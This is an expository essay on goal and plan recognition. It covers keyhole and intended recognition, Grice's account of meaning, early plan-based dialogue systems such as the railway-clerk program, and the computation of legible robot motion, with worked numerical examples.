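# Keyhole and intended recognition: inferring goals from people who are merely watched and from people who want to be understood

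## Watching someone and being addressed by them: the two kinds of goal recognition

Plan recognition is the task of inferring an agent's goal, and the plan for reaching it, from what the agent does or says. If a woman alone in a kitchen walks to a cupboard and reaches for the handle, anyone watching through the window would guess that she wants to open it. On another day, she walks to the same cupboard with a stack of plates in one arm and a friend standing nearby. She glances at the friend and swings her free hand towards the door in a wide, slow arc, so that the friend will open it. Her destination and most of her walk are the same, but this time she intends part of what she does to show the friend what she wants.

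Watching through the window is an example of what computer scientists call keyhole recognition, in which the observed agent is unaware of the observer or indifferent to it. The friend's task is intended recognition, because the woman acts partly so that he will recognise her goal. Both terms come from Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982; later papers usually give the date as 1981), in *Beyond question answering*, a chapter on question-answering systems that work out their users' unstated plans. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, writes that the observer can assume the agent deliberately structures its activities to make its intentions clear in intended recognition, but not in keyhole recognition.

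Some actors want to hide their goals. *A Simplistic Approach to Keyhole Plan Recognition* (Waern and Stenborg, 1995) calls recognition obstructed when the actor knows about the observer and interferes with it. The conference tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)* (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026) calls the same case adversarial, and its examples include research on choosing a path that hides its destination for as long as possible.

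Definitions of intended recognition differ. The thesis *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) defines it by awareness, meaning that the observed agent knows about the recognition and so usually cooperates with it. But awareness alone changes little. A shopper who knows about the security camera and doesn't care buys bread exactly as she would without it, and a footnote in the same thesis counts such indifferent agents as keyhole cases. The important distinction is whether the actor's choice of action depends on what an observer will conclude from it.

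Most technical work has been on keyhole recognition. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, reported that the vast majority of plan recognition methods at the time assumed that the agent was unaware of being observed. That assumption is right for many applications. Goldman, Geib and Miller, for instance, built the model in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (1999) for the keyhole case because that was the problem in their applications. The assumption is also easier to build on. A cooperative actor offers more information in principle, as Waern and Stenborg point out, but to extract it an observer needs to know something of the actor's language and knowledge of the domain, and sometimes has to reason about how competent the actor thinks the observer is. Unlike the person at the window, the friend in the kitchen has to consider what the woman thinks he can see.

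### Running the planning backwards

Kautz gives an example that shows how a keyhole observer reasons and how it can go wrong. In the observer's library of plans, hunting means getting a gun and going to the woods, robbing a bank means getting a gun and going to a bank, and cashing a cheque means only going to a bank. The observer sees someone get a gun, which fits either hunting or robbery, and then go to a bank. The person might be robbing the bank, or they might be cashing a cheque on the way to a hunting trip. Kautz's rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest separate plans, so the observer concludes that it is watching a robbery.

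Most people would hesitate, since far more people cash cheques than rob banks. Kautz grants that a probabilistic treatment has the advantage here, because it can represent some plans as likelier than others before any evidence comes in. Inverse planning is a treatment of this kind. (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used the phrase in the title of a 2007 paper, *Goal inference as inverse planning*.) It applies Bayes' rule to goals:

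P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Here "actions" stands for what the observer has seen so far, and "goal" for one of several candidates. The prior, P(goal), is how likely the observer thought that goal was before seeing any actions. The actor model, P(actions | goal), is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The result, P(goal | actions), is how likely the observer thinks each goal is after watching. The sign ∝ ("proportional to") means that the formula leaves out the division.

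The actor model needs some theory of how people choose. Inverse planning assumes that they plan roughly rationally:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(value / temperature)

The value is how good the action is for someone with that goal, weighing progress against effort. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in value into ratios of probability, and this time the normalization is over the actions available to the actor. The temperature is a positive number that sets how noisily the actor chooses. Near zero, the actor almost always takes the best action. At a very high temperature, every action is about equally likely whatever the goal, so the observer learns almost nothing from watching. For a sequence of actions, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps. This assumption is usually called noisy rationality. The noise is needed because a model that allowed only perfect choices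 would permanently rule out the true goal after a single clumsy step.

The kitchen example can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose a kettle stands just to the right of the cupboard, and the observer considers the woman equally likely to want either. She can reach straight ahead or in a wide arc to the left. A straight reach takes one unit of effort whichever she wants. The arc takes two units if she wants the cupboard and four if she wants the kettle, because she then has to come all the way back. Value is minus the effort, and the temperature is one. The formula then gives the first two rows of the table.

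The last two rows describe a different woman, who wants the friend to know where she is heading. Suppose she makes the arc nine times in ten when she wants the cupboard, and once in a hundred when she wants the kettle.

| Actor | Movement | Probability if she wants the cupboard | Probability if she wants the kettle | Belief that she wants the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only doing the task | Straight reach | 0.731 | 0.953 | 43% |
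| Only doing the task | Wide arc | 0.269 | 0.047 | 85% |
| Also helping the friend to read her | Straight reach | 0.100 | 0.990 | 9% |
| Also helping the friend to read her | Wide arc | 0.900 | 0.010 | 99% |

Every row uses Bayes' rule with a prior of one half. Only P(actions | goal) differs. (The prior might also shift, since people turn to a helper mostly for things a helper can do, but that shift would reflect which goals people bring to helpers and would occur even if nobody ever exaggerated a movement.) The arc is evidence for the cupboard under both models, so an observer using the keyhole model still gets the right answer, but with less confidence than it could have had. The straight reach gives the person at the window almost no evidence of her goal, but a friend who is right to expect a signal can take it as good evidence that she wants the kettle.

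### Grice's condition and three grades of action

The table treats the arc as a movement that is easier to read, but leaves out whether the friend has to notice that she meant him to read it. The philosopher H. P. Grice supplied the missing distinction in *Meaning* (1957), where he asked how telling somebody something differs from merely getting them to think it. His answer, roughly, was that a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. "Utterance" here covers gestures and drawings as well as words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* splits this into three intentions: the hearer should come to believe something, should recognise that the speaker wants this, and should believe it for that reason. When the speaker is asking for something, the intended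 effect is an action instead of a belief.

Grice reached this condition through cases that fall short of it. A man leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends the detective to form a belief, but he has not told the detective anything. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping she will help. Even if the child is open about this, it has told her nothing in Grice's sense, because the pallor would have alarmed her anyway. Similarly, a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X would lead Mr X to the same conclusion whether someone showed it to him or he found it by accident. A drawing of the scene is different, because its effect on him depends greatly on whether he takes it for information or for a doodle.

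These cases suggest testing how the observer's conclusion changes when the observer learns that the actor meant them to see the act. With the handkerchief, the observer no longer has reason to believe the conclusion, so the man has to hide his part in it. This is adversarial recognition made to look like keyhole recognition. The photograph remains just as convincing. With the drawing, the conclusion depended on that knowledge from the start.

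Actions other than planted evidence come in three grades. At the lowest, the actor is unaware of being watched or indifferent to it, like the woman alone in her kitchen. At the next, the actor makes the action easy to read. The woman widens the arc of her hand so that her friend can see where she is going, and this works even if he takes it for an ordinary reach, because he would still be 85% sure. At the highest, the actor openly means the action as a message. Her glance at the friend does not itself help to open a cupboard, so it can only help if he realises that she is asking him to do something. Developmental psychologists use the term "ostensive cue" for a signal like this, which tells the receiver that what follows is meant for him.

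The plan recognition literature defines intended recognition to include both upper grades, since in both the actor structures her actions in order to be understood. Grice's condition covers only the top grade. Two of his examples about requests show the difference. To get a greedy man out of the room, one could throw a pound note out of the window or point at the door. The note can work even if the man doesn't see through the trick, but pointing works only if he understands what the other person wants.

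An observer can't always tell from the shape of an action alone which actor model to use. A person can frown deliberately to convey displeasure, and the frown may look exactly like a spontaneous one. Grice worried that this defeated his account, since an onlooker would conclude from either frown that the person was displeased. He replied that the deliberate frown has this effect only if the onlooker takes it as intended to convey displeasure. If the onlooker sees that the frown is deliberate but thinks it has some other purpose, the inference weakens or disappears.

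Philosophers have found many counterexamples to Grice's analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a railway employee who reads out the departures because the job requires it and doesn't care whether any passenger believes them. By Grice's condition the employee means nothing, yet the employee is plainly telling passengers when the train leaves. The case is also awkward for the keyhole definition, because the employee is indifferent to the audience, yet everyone is right to treat the announcement as a message. Established conventions can evidently give words some of the meaning that Grice attributed to speakers' intentions. The objection is weaker against requests, where the speaker normally does want the listener to do something.

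### Omissions, detours and repetitions

The grades matter in practice because the same feature of behaviour is evidence of different things in each.

A keyhole observer can learn from an omission only to the extent that the goal would have made the missing action likely. Waern and Stenborg observe that people at a computer drop a goal or change their method without considering whether the machine should know, so their silence is no evidence of whether the old plan still stands. In a conversation about a shared task, people are expected to signal a change of plan, so silence is a reason to think that the plan continues. An actor who is making her movements easy to read falls in between. What she leaves out is evidence against the goals for which she would have included it, as with the straight reach in the table. Omissions in speech can be stronger evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy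 notes that when a professor says that some students have passed the exam, listeners gather that not all of them have. Seeing two cheerful students leave the building would not support that conclusion, but listeners can draw it from the professor's words because they expect the professor to say as much as the occasion needs.

To a keyhole observer, a detour on the way to a goal is evidence against that goal. A method by Ramírez and Geffner, which Mirsky and colleagues present in their tutorial, quantifies this. For each candidate goal, the observer computes the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. If L is the first cost minus the second, the goal scores about 1 / (1 + exp(β × L)), where β sets how sharply extra cost lowers the score. The score is one half when the observed actions add no cost, and it falls as the detour grows. Now suppose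 that a host leads a guest down a dark hall to the bathroom and keeps to the far wall to avoid a loose floorboard that the guest doesn't know about. By this method, the longer route counts against the bathroom as the goal. But a guest who realises that the host is showing him the way learns from the detour where to put his feet. Alternatively, the host may have kept to the far wall only because the shorter route runs close to the bedroom door and would have left the guest unsure of the destination for longer. In that case the detour was meant to make the destination clearer, and the floor is safe.

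Repetition is the easiest of the three to misread. Waern and Stenborg wanted to infer from people's behaviour at the screen which articles interested them on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They videotaped two users who thought aloud and studied three more who worked in silence. They had expected long reading times, or going back and forth within an article, to indicate interest. Several users did this when they could not tell whether an article was interesting, and in every case the researchers observed, the reader finally decided it was irrelevant. Five people is a very small sample, but the explanation applies more generally. People who are not addressing anyone repeat themselves because they are confused or because the last attempt failed. If a woman alone tugs at a cupboard handle three times, the door is probably stuck. If she is making herself easy to read, she may repeat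 a reach to give a slow watcher another look. If she raps on the door three times while looking at her friend, the repetition is part of the request, and she means that he should hurry up or that he has gone to the wrong cupboard.

An observer can therefore make two mistakes. The first is to read a message as mere behaviour. A guest does this if he takes the host's route for a bad habit, walks straight across the hall and puts his foot through the floorboard. The second is to read mere behaviour as a message. Someone sees the woman reach straight ahead and reasons that she would have swept her arm to the left if she had wanted the cupboard. He is 91% confident that she wants the kettle, so he fills it for her. But she hadn't noticed that anyone was there, so the odds based on her reach were actually close to even.

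## How early dialogue systems recognised the plan behind a question

Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, describes three settings in which someone asks a robot "Do you have a watch?" If the person has just glanced at a bare wrist, a good answer might be "Yes, it's 4:30". If they have been arguing with a friend about what watches robots wear, it might be "Yes, it's a Rolex". If they are trapped in a burning room and need a watch to build an escape device, it might just be "Yes". The robot can choose well only if it works out what the person is trying to do.

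In the late 1970s Raymond Perrault, James Allen and Philip Cohen worked out how a computer might recognise the plan behind a question. They treated speaking as one more kind of action that people plan.

### Utterances as steps in a plan

Planning programs of the time represented each action as an operator, with preconditions that must hold before the action and effects that hold afterwards. Putting one block on another, for example, requires that neither has anything on top of it, and the effect is that the first block is on the second. The programs started from a goal, found an action that would achieve it, and then looked for ways to achieve that action's preconditions.

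Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, applied the same scheme to informing and requesting. These operators change what people believe and want instead of where blocks are. Perrault and Allen (1980), in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, revised the definitions roughly as follows:

| Act | Before it | How it works | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
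| Inform | The speaker knows a fact and wants to tell the hearer | The hearer believes that the speaker wants them to know it | The hearer knows the fact |
| Request | The speaker wants the hearer to do something | The hearer believes that the speaker wants this | The hearer wants to do it |

The third column gives Grice's condition in a form that a planning program can use. Speakers can't put a belief or desire directly into a hearer's head, so they show what they want the hearer to believe or do, and the hearer decides whether to go along with it. In this scheme, a question is a request for the hearer to inform the speaker.

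*Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) describes a program called OSCAR that planned its utterances. If OSCAR's goal is to enter a room, the door is closed, and it believes the user is inside, it can plan to ask the user to open the door. If opening the door takes a key and OSCAR believes the user doesn't know where the key is, it adds that the key is in the closet.

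To understand an utterance, a hearer works backwards from it to the speaker's plan. If the speaker wants an action done, they probably want its effects. If they want a precondition of some action to hold, they probably want to do that action. These rules only produce guesses, so Perrault and Allen's program rates the plans it infers. It lowers a plan's rating if an action in it would achieve something already true, or if the person who is supposed to act can't do so. When several incompatible guesses are possible at one point, the program divides the rating among them.

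### The clerk at the railway station

Perrault and Allen tested their program by having it simulate an information clerk at a railway station. Perrault and colleagues' examples trace the clerk's reasoning from question to answer. A passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk replies, "At 6:15 at Gate 7," although the passenger hadn't asked about the gate.

The clerk hears a request for the departure time. Granting it would let the passenger know the time, so the passenger presumably wants to know it. People need to know when a train leaves in order to catch it, so the passenger probably wants to board. This fits the clerk's expectation that passengers at this station want either to board a departing train or to meet an arriving one. The clerk then checks the passenger's plan for obstacles, which are preconditions the passenger can't yet meet. The passenger doesn't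 know the time and probably doesn't know the gate, so a helpful clerk adopts the passenger's goal and supplies both. If there were no more trains that day, the clerk would say so, because a departure time alone would leave a worse obstacle in place.

The method also works on questions that aren't complete sentences. Another passenger says only, "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" 3:15 could be an arrival or departure time, but only departing trains have a destination other than Toronto, where the station is, so this passenger must want to board. They evidently know the time, since they just said it, but they probably don't know the gate, so the clerk says "Gate 8".

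Sometimes two plans fit a question equally well. "When is the Windsor train?" could come from someone travelling to Windsor or from someone meeting a friend who is arriving from there. The clerk then plans its own question, "The train to Windsor?", and gives the time once the passenger says yes.

Most of this would work even if the passenger didn't intend the clerk to discover the plan. A clerk who overheard someone muttering about the Montreal train could work out that they needed a gate number and call it out. Perrault and Allen give a similar example in which a customer asks where the steaks are and the shop clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk infers that the customer wants steaks and decides to get them, though the customer may have meant to fetch them without help. This is keyhole recognition followed by an offer of help, even though the customer spoke directly to the clerk.

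### When the speaker means the plan to be found

Suppose someone asks, "Do you know the secret?" The hearer might take this as a yes-or-no question, guess that the speaker would like to know the secret, and tell it out of kindness. Or the hearer might realise that the speaker meant them to make that guess and to tell the secret because of it. The speaker hears the secret either way, but has asked for it only in the second case. In that case, a hearer who keeps quiet has refused a request rather than merely not volunteered the secret.

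Perrault and Allen represent the difference between keyhole and intended recognition by adding a layer of belief. In keyhole recognition, the hearer reasons about what the speaker wants, while in intended recognition the hearer reasons about what the speaker wants the hearer to recognise that the speaker wants. The same rules apply inside the extra layer, so if the speaker wants the hearer to recognise that the speaker wants an action done, the speaker probably also wants the hearer to recognise that the speaker wants its effects.

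The extra layer limits which beliefs the hearer can use. Private knowledge can help a hearer see what somebody needs, but it is a poor guide to what that person meant. Perrault and colleagues hold that hearers can treat an inference as intended if they can draw it from knowledge they share with the speaker. They illustrate this with a woman at a party holding a martini glass. Jones believes the glass contains water, but he is certain that everyone else thinks it contains a martini and thinks he does too. If Smith asks him who the woman holding the martini is, Jones knows whom Smith means. If Smith asks about the woman holding the water, Jones won't take him to mean her, because he doesn't believe Smith knows about the water.

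Shared knowledge also explains how a question can work as a request. When someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", both people usually know that the hearer can. The answer would tell the speaker nothing new, so the hearer looks for another purpose and infers that the speaker wants the salt.

The hearer also needs to know when to stop drawing inferences. Perrault and Allen generally prefer the inferences that the speaker intended. But when these lead to several incompatible conclusions, the hearer should fall back on a simpler reading, because the speaker couldn't have counted on the hearer to pick the right conclusion.

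People who ask whether something is so may want it to be so, or may want it not to be. If someone asks, "Do you know that the train is late?", the rules therefore suggest that the speaker wants the hearer either to know this or not to know it. The hearer can rule out the second possibility, because asking the question reveals the delay, and can take the question as a way of passing on the news. If someone asks, "Do you believe that the train is late?", the speaker might want the hearer to believe it or not to believe it, and the hearer has no basis for choosing between the two. The hearer therefore takes it as an ordinary question and answers it.

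The stopping rule limits only what a hearer can treat as intended by the speaker. The station clerk may still privately guess a passenger's plan, or ask about it. *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans* (Sidner and Israel, 1981) considers speakers who state a goal without saying what the hearer should do about it. Its model infers the intended response from the speaker's plan and the speaker's beliefs about the domain and the hearer's abilities. For example, "I'm locked out" is more likely to be a request when the speaker thinks the hearer has a key.

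### Why a keyhole observer has to keep its options open

Kautz's observer, by contrast, leaves ambiguity unresolved. If it has seen only that someone got a gun, it concludes that the person is going hunting or robbing a bank. In general, Kautz lets the observer conclude whatever is common to all the simplest explanations of what it has seen. Further information can overturn a simple explanation. If the observer has seen someone get a gun and go to a bank, but then learns that there was no robbery, it concludes that the person has two separate plans, hunting and cashing a cheque.

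These conclusions follow by ordinary logic because Kautz assumes that the observer's library contains every possible plan and that every action belongs to one of them. He criticises the kind of rules that Allen used because they generate enormous numbers of possible plans, and because the formal theory doesn't cover which rules to apply or when to stop. That is a fair criticism of Perrault and Allen's ratings, which are rules of thumb. But their stopping rule relies on the speaker having a reason to avoid ambiguity, which Kautz's observer can't assume about the man with the gun.

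Each approach therefore goes wrong when applied to the other case. An observer who used the stopping rule and couldn't tell hunting from robbery would decide that the man had no purpose beyond getting a gun. A hearer who used Kautz's method and was asked "Do you believe that the train is late?" would keep wondering whether the speaker wanted them to believe it or to doubt it, when the speaker only wanted an answer.

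People seem to keep one hypothesis about someone's goal rather than a full list of possibilities, even when they are only observing. Blaylock describes experiments from the 1970s in which people read a sequence of someone's actions and periodically summarised what the person was trying to do. Even when the actions were very ambiguous, the readers gave a single hypothesis, sometimes one as sketchy as "John is getting something to eat." They replaced it when a later action contradicted it. Blaylock designed his recogniser to work similarly, revising one hypothesis as little as possible when it turned out to be wrong. The recogniser was meant for TRIPS, a University of Rochester dialogue system that its developers were adapting to help people respond to emergency calls.

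### A clear bent tube

A hearer may do the same thing whether acting on their own guess or on an intention the speaker made plain. Cohen (1980), in *Signalling the Interpretation of Indirect Speech Acts*, illustrates this with an expert teaching a novice by teletype to assemble a toy water pump. The expert types that they need a clear bent tube for the bottom hole. The novice fits the tube and replies, "OK, it's done." The expert then tells the novice to start pumping.

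The novice might have read the expert's message as a plain statement about the pump and decided, from her private beliefs about the expert's plan, that fitting the tube would help. Or she might have concluded that the expert wanted them both to understand that she should fit it, which would make the message a request. Perrault and Allen's preference for intended inferences favours the request, because both people know that fitting the tube is the relevant step and that the expert is there to direct the work.

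Cohen finds evidence for the request in the novice's use of "it". A writer can normally use "it" only for something that the reader also has in mind. If the novice had fitted the tube on her own initiative, the expert might not have been thinking of that action, and the novice would have needed to write something like "I've put the bent tube on". By writing "it's done", she treats fitting the tube as something they both knew she was supposed to do.

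Cohen made up this exchange, though he reports that experiments over telephone and teletype were showing similar patterns. The evidence from "it" also depends on his assumption that recognising a shared goal brings that goal to both people's attention. Still, the exchange suggests how speakers can check how a hearer understood them. If the novice had said that she had fitted a tube because she thought it might help, the expert would have learned that she hadn't taken his message as a request.

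### People who plan on false beliefs

A hearer can't work out someone's plan by assuming that the person knows what the hearer knows. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, criticises earlier systems for assuming this about actions. Allen's program used a single set of operators to represent both the system's and the user's beliefs about what actions achieve.

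In Pollack's main example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. Tom is the system manager, and permissions don't apply to system managers. A dialogue system that assumed the user knew this would have trouble inferring why the user wanted to change the permissions. A good answer gives the command but warns that it won't keep Tom out.

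To produce answers like this, Pollack treats a plan as a set of the planner's beliefs and intentions. The user intends to change the permissions, intends to stop Tom by doing so, and believes that this will work. It is still the user's plan even though the belief is false. The answerer can then say whether the plan fails because the user can't carry out one of the actions or because the actions, though possible, won't achieve the goal.

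The answerer also has to find a belief that explains the mistake. In one version of the rules, the answerer assumes the user understands permissions but doesn't know Tom's job, and replies that Tom is the system manager. In another, the answerer assumes the user has overlooked the exception for system managers, and explains it. If no such belief is plausible, the question makes no sense to the answerer. For example, if someone asks how to stand on his head because he wants to talk to Kathy, the answerer will probably say "Huh?"

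Pollack's program, SPIRIT, handled only a few examples about computer mail, and it assumed that the answerer was always right. A system can meet her objection without giving up intended recognition. The answerer should use the beliefs it can reasonably attribute to the user to work out what the user meant, and its own beliefs to decide what to say. This means relaxing the rule about shared knowledge, because the answerer needs the user's false belief about the file to understand the question, even though it doesn't share that belief.

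### What the plan leaves out

A different objection is that an utterance means more than the speaker's plan can explain. A traveller who overhears the clerk say there won't be a train until tomorrow learns about the timetable, although the clerk had no plan involving that traveller. The clerk also had to understand the words "to Windsor" before he could work out the passenger's plan.

Perrault and Allen can accept both points, since each of their chains of inference starts from an utterance whose literal content the hearer already understands. The plan then helps to explain what the speaker is doing with that content. Sometimes the content alone doesn't show what the speaker wants. Perrault and colleagues imagine a shady businessman who hears from his secretary that the tax office is on the phone and replies, "I'm not here." Although the sentence is false, the secretary understands that he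 wants the caller to be told he is out.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns wording. "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request, while "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally isn't. Perrault and Allen admit that their rules treat the two alike, and suspect that the ratings would have to take account of grammar. The word "please" causes a similar problem. People say "Please, it's cold in here" to get someone to close a window, but "It's cold in here, please" sounds wrong. Hearers evidently rely on conventions about wording as well as on reasoning about plans.

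In later work, the hearer looked for a plan shared with the speaker rather than the speaker's own plan. The railway clerk helps with the passenger's plan, but the expert and the novice are building the pump together. Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner's theory of such joint activities, SharedPlans, builds on Pollack's view of plans as beliefs and intentions. It adds beliefs that the partners must hold mutually, for example about which steps will do the job. In Karen Lochbaum's 1998 dialogue model, the hearer interprets an utterance by working out what it contributes to a plan the partners are still making. If one partner asks how to attach a tube, the hearer can take the question as a way to get knowledge they need for that step. The partners can therefore start with different ideas about how to do something and use the conversation to reach agreement.

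Cohen has continued to build systems that work much like the clerk. In 2023 he and Lucian Galescu described Eva, a dialogue system that infers a user's plan, checks it for obstacles and plans its own utterances to help overcome them. Eva represents the user's beliefs separately from its own, as Pollack recommended. Because its utterances come from explicit plans, it can also tell the user why it said something.

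## How a robot computes a movement that reveals its goal

Unlike Eva, a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles on a table usually can't tell people what it is trying to do, but someone clearing the table alongside it needs to know which bottle to leave alone. The robot can help by choosing a path that reveals its target early. To choose one, it has to predict what the person will conclude from each path it could take, so it simulates that person's inference as part of its planning.

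*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) presents a way to compute movements that reveal a robot's goal, and distinguishes two properties that people tend to confuse. Predictable motion is what a watcher who already knows the goal would expect, usually the most efficient movement. Legible motion lets a watcher who doesn't know the goal infer it early and confidently. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compares the difference to handwriting. People write carefully when somebody else has to read the result, but a reader wouldn't expect to find such careful handwriting in a friend's diary.

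If the robot has only one plausible target, the expected movement is also the clear one. This is no longer true when several possible targets stand close together. Someone who knew the robot was reaching for the right-hand of two bottles would expect a direct reach, but for much of the way that movement also looks like a reach for the left-hand bottle.

### From cost to belief

Both properties depend on a cost function, C, which measures how inefficient a path would seem to the observer. The simplest choice is the path's length. The most predictable path to a goal has the lowest cost, and Dragan and colleagues score any other path's predictability as exp(−C).

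For legibility, the robot needs to know how likely the observer thinks each goal is after seeing part of the path. As in inverse planning, this depends on how probable that part of the path would be for each goal. Dragan and Srinivasa imagine every path from the start to the goal, with cheap paths exponentially likelier than expensive ones. They then ask what share of the total probability belongs to paths that begin the way the robot has begun. Nobody can add up all those paths, so they approximate each sum by its cheapest member. The result is:

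P(goal | path so far) ∝ [exp(−C(path so far) − V(here, goal)) / exp(−V(start, goal))] × P(goal)

V is the lowest cost of any path between two points. The top of the fraction uses the cost of the movement so far plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the robot's current position, and the bottom uses the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the start. A goal therefore looks likely if the movement so far could be the beginning of an efficient trip to it. Without the bottom of the fraction, a nearby goal would look likelier than a distant one before the robot had moved, because the path to it has a lower cost.

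The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) sets how much weight each moment of the movement gets. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration, so the weight is greatest at the start and falls to zero on arrival.

The observer in these formulas is a keyhole observer, and the robot picks a path that will lead this observer to infer its goal correctly. Legible motion therefore belongs to the middle grade of action, which is easy to read but not openly a message. A person who expected help from the robot could learn more from the same movement, but the robot's calculation leaves this out.

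### Two goals and four paths

Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), and the two objects are A at (−1, 4) and B at (1, 4). The robot wants B. The observer thinks A and B equally likely beforehand, and cost is path length. Both objects are √17, or about 4.12 units, from the start, so the bottom of the fraction is the same for both. The cost already spent is the same for both too. All that remains is how much farther the hand now is from A than from B:

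P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(distance to A − distance to B)))

Halfway along the straight line to B, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.06 from B and 2.50 from A. The difference of 0.44 makes the observer 61% sure that the goal is B. If the hand instead passes through (1, 2), it is 2.00 from B and 2.83 from A at that point, and the observer is 70% sure. If it passes through (2, 2), the distances are 2.24 and 3.61, and the observer is 80% sure.

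The table adds the legibility score for each path, assuming that the hand moves at a steady speed and every trip takes the same time. The last row shows a deliberately absurd path that swings out to (10, 2).

| Path to B | Length | Extra length | Belief in B at the point named | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, through (0.5, 2) | 4.12 | none | 61% | 0.58 |
| Through (1, 2) | 4.24 | 2.7% | 70% | 0.61 |
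| Through (2, 2) | 5.06 | 23% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Through (10, 2) | 19.42 | 371% | 88% | 0.80 |

The first bend raises the observer's belief by nine percentage points and adds less than 3% to the distance traveled. Raising it another ten points adds about another 20%. Dragan and Srinivasa computed a similar tradeoff for HERB, a two-armed robot reaching for one of two objects. A more direct path scored 0.54 for predictability and 0.63 for legibility, while a path that curved away from the wrong object scored 0.42 and 0.67.

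How much the robot has to exaggerate depends on the scene. If A and B were only one unit apart, at (−0.5, 4) and (0.5, 4), the observer would be just 53% sure of the goal when the robot was halfway along the straight path. If every distance in the original scene were doubled, the observer would be 71% sure at that point, because heading the wrong way would waste more effort. Dragan and Srinivasa found that their computed movements bent more when the goals were close together or the reach was short.

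### How the robot finds the path

A robot can easily compare four paths, but it has infinitely many to choose from. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) presents a way to search them. The robot represents a path as a series of points and starts from the most predictable one. It calculates how a small shift at each point would change the legibility score, then moves the points in the direction that raises the score. It keeps each change small and spreads it along the neighbouring points so that the path stays smooth. The robot repeats this many times, and when there are two possible goals, the path gradually bends away from the wrong one.

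Animators call this bowing exaggeration, one of the twelve traditional principles of animation. The bowing follows from the observer model without being programmed in, because moving away from A is the quickest way to make A an inefficient explanation of what the robot is doing.

The same calculation produces less obvious results in other scenes. When the true goal stands between two others, the most legible path is the straight one, since a bend to either side would suggest the goal on that side. When there is an obstacle, the path may pass closer to it than the observer would expect, if that helps the observer tell the goals apart. A different f(t) moves the exaggeration earlier or later. The search can settle on a path that is better than similar paths but may not be the best overall, so the result may depend on where the search started.

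How fast the robot can plan the movement depends mostly on how fast it can compute V, because it needs the lowest cost from every point it considers to every candidate goal. Dragan and Srinivasa usually set C to half the sum of squared velocities rather than to path length. This gives a simple formula for V, so the search runs in real time even for an arm with many joints. When there are obstacles, there is generally no such formula, and the robot has to approximate V.

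### Why efficiency needs a limit

The absurd path in the table has the best legibility score of the four because the model observer's beliefs depend on where the hand is, not on how it got there. The cost of the movement so far lowers the probability of every goal by the same factor, so it cancels, as in the example, when the probabilities are made to add up to 100%. A hand that circled the table three times before arriving at (1, 2) would leave the observer 70% sure of B, just as if it had come directly.

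With path length as the cost, the observer's belief in B can't rise above 88%, because A and B are two units apart and the hand can never be more than two units farther from A than from B. With squared velocity as the cost, this limit disappears. If the cost of finishing is half the squared remaining distance, the observer would be 88% sure of B at (1, 2), 98% sure at (2, 2), and closer to certain the farther out the hand went. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with this cost and two goals, moving farther from the wrong goal always raises the legibility score, so a robot that maximises only legibility can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

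A real observer who saw a robot's hand fly off to (10, 2) would probably stop comparing A with B and decide that the robot was broken or wanted something else. The model doesn't include these possibilities. If it did, the wasted cost would no longer cancel, because a broken robot is not especially unlikely to take a wasteful path.

Dragan and Srinivasa keep the model but limit how far the robot can rely on it. They require C ≤ β, where β is the maximum cost, and call the permitted paths a trust region. The search proceeds as before until the path reaches the limit. At the limit, each step leaves out the part of the change that would add cost. In the example, a limit 5% above the shortest length would allow the path through (1, 2) and exclude the two longer detours. They chose β by testing when further exaggeration stopped helping people, and they acknowledge that the limit does not correct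 the observer model.

Another solution is to penalize inefficiency directly. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) does this for a service robot that carries orders to people in a restaurant and keeps replanning the next stretch of its route. The planner first works out its normal path to each person. It then looks for a route that is efficient by its usual measure, resembles the path to the right person and doesn't resemble the others. It measures resemblance by comparing directions of travel, so once the robot is pointing the right way, going farther doesn't increase the resemblance.

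Amirian and colleagues also question the assumption that the observer sees the whole movement. Their planner gives no credit for the parts of a route outside a person's field of view, which they assume is 120 degrees wide, and adds a penalty for leaving that field. If a customer is looking to the left, the robot shifts its route into the customer's view. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) applies the same idea to a maze where the observer can see only three cells. The best route passes through one of those cells early to reduce the observer's uncertainty sooner. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) point out that most research on legible motion still scores the entire trajectory as if the observer could reliably see all of it.

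### Plans made of separate steps

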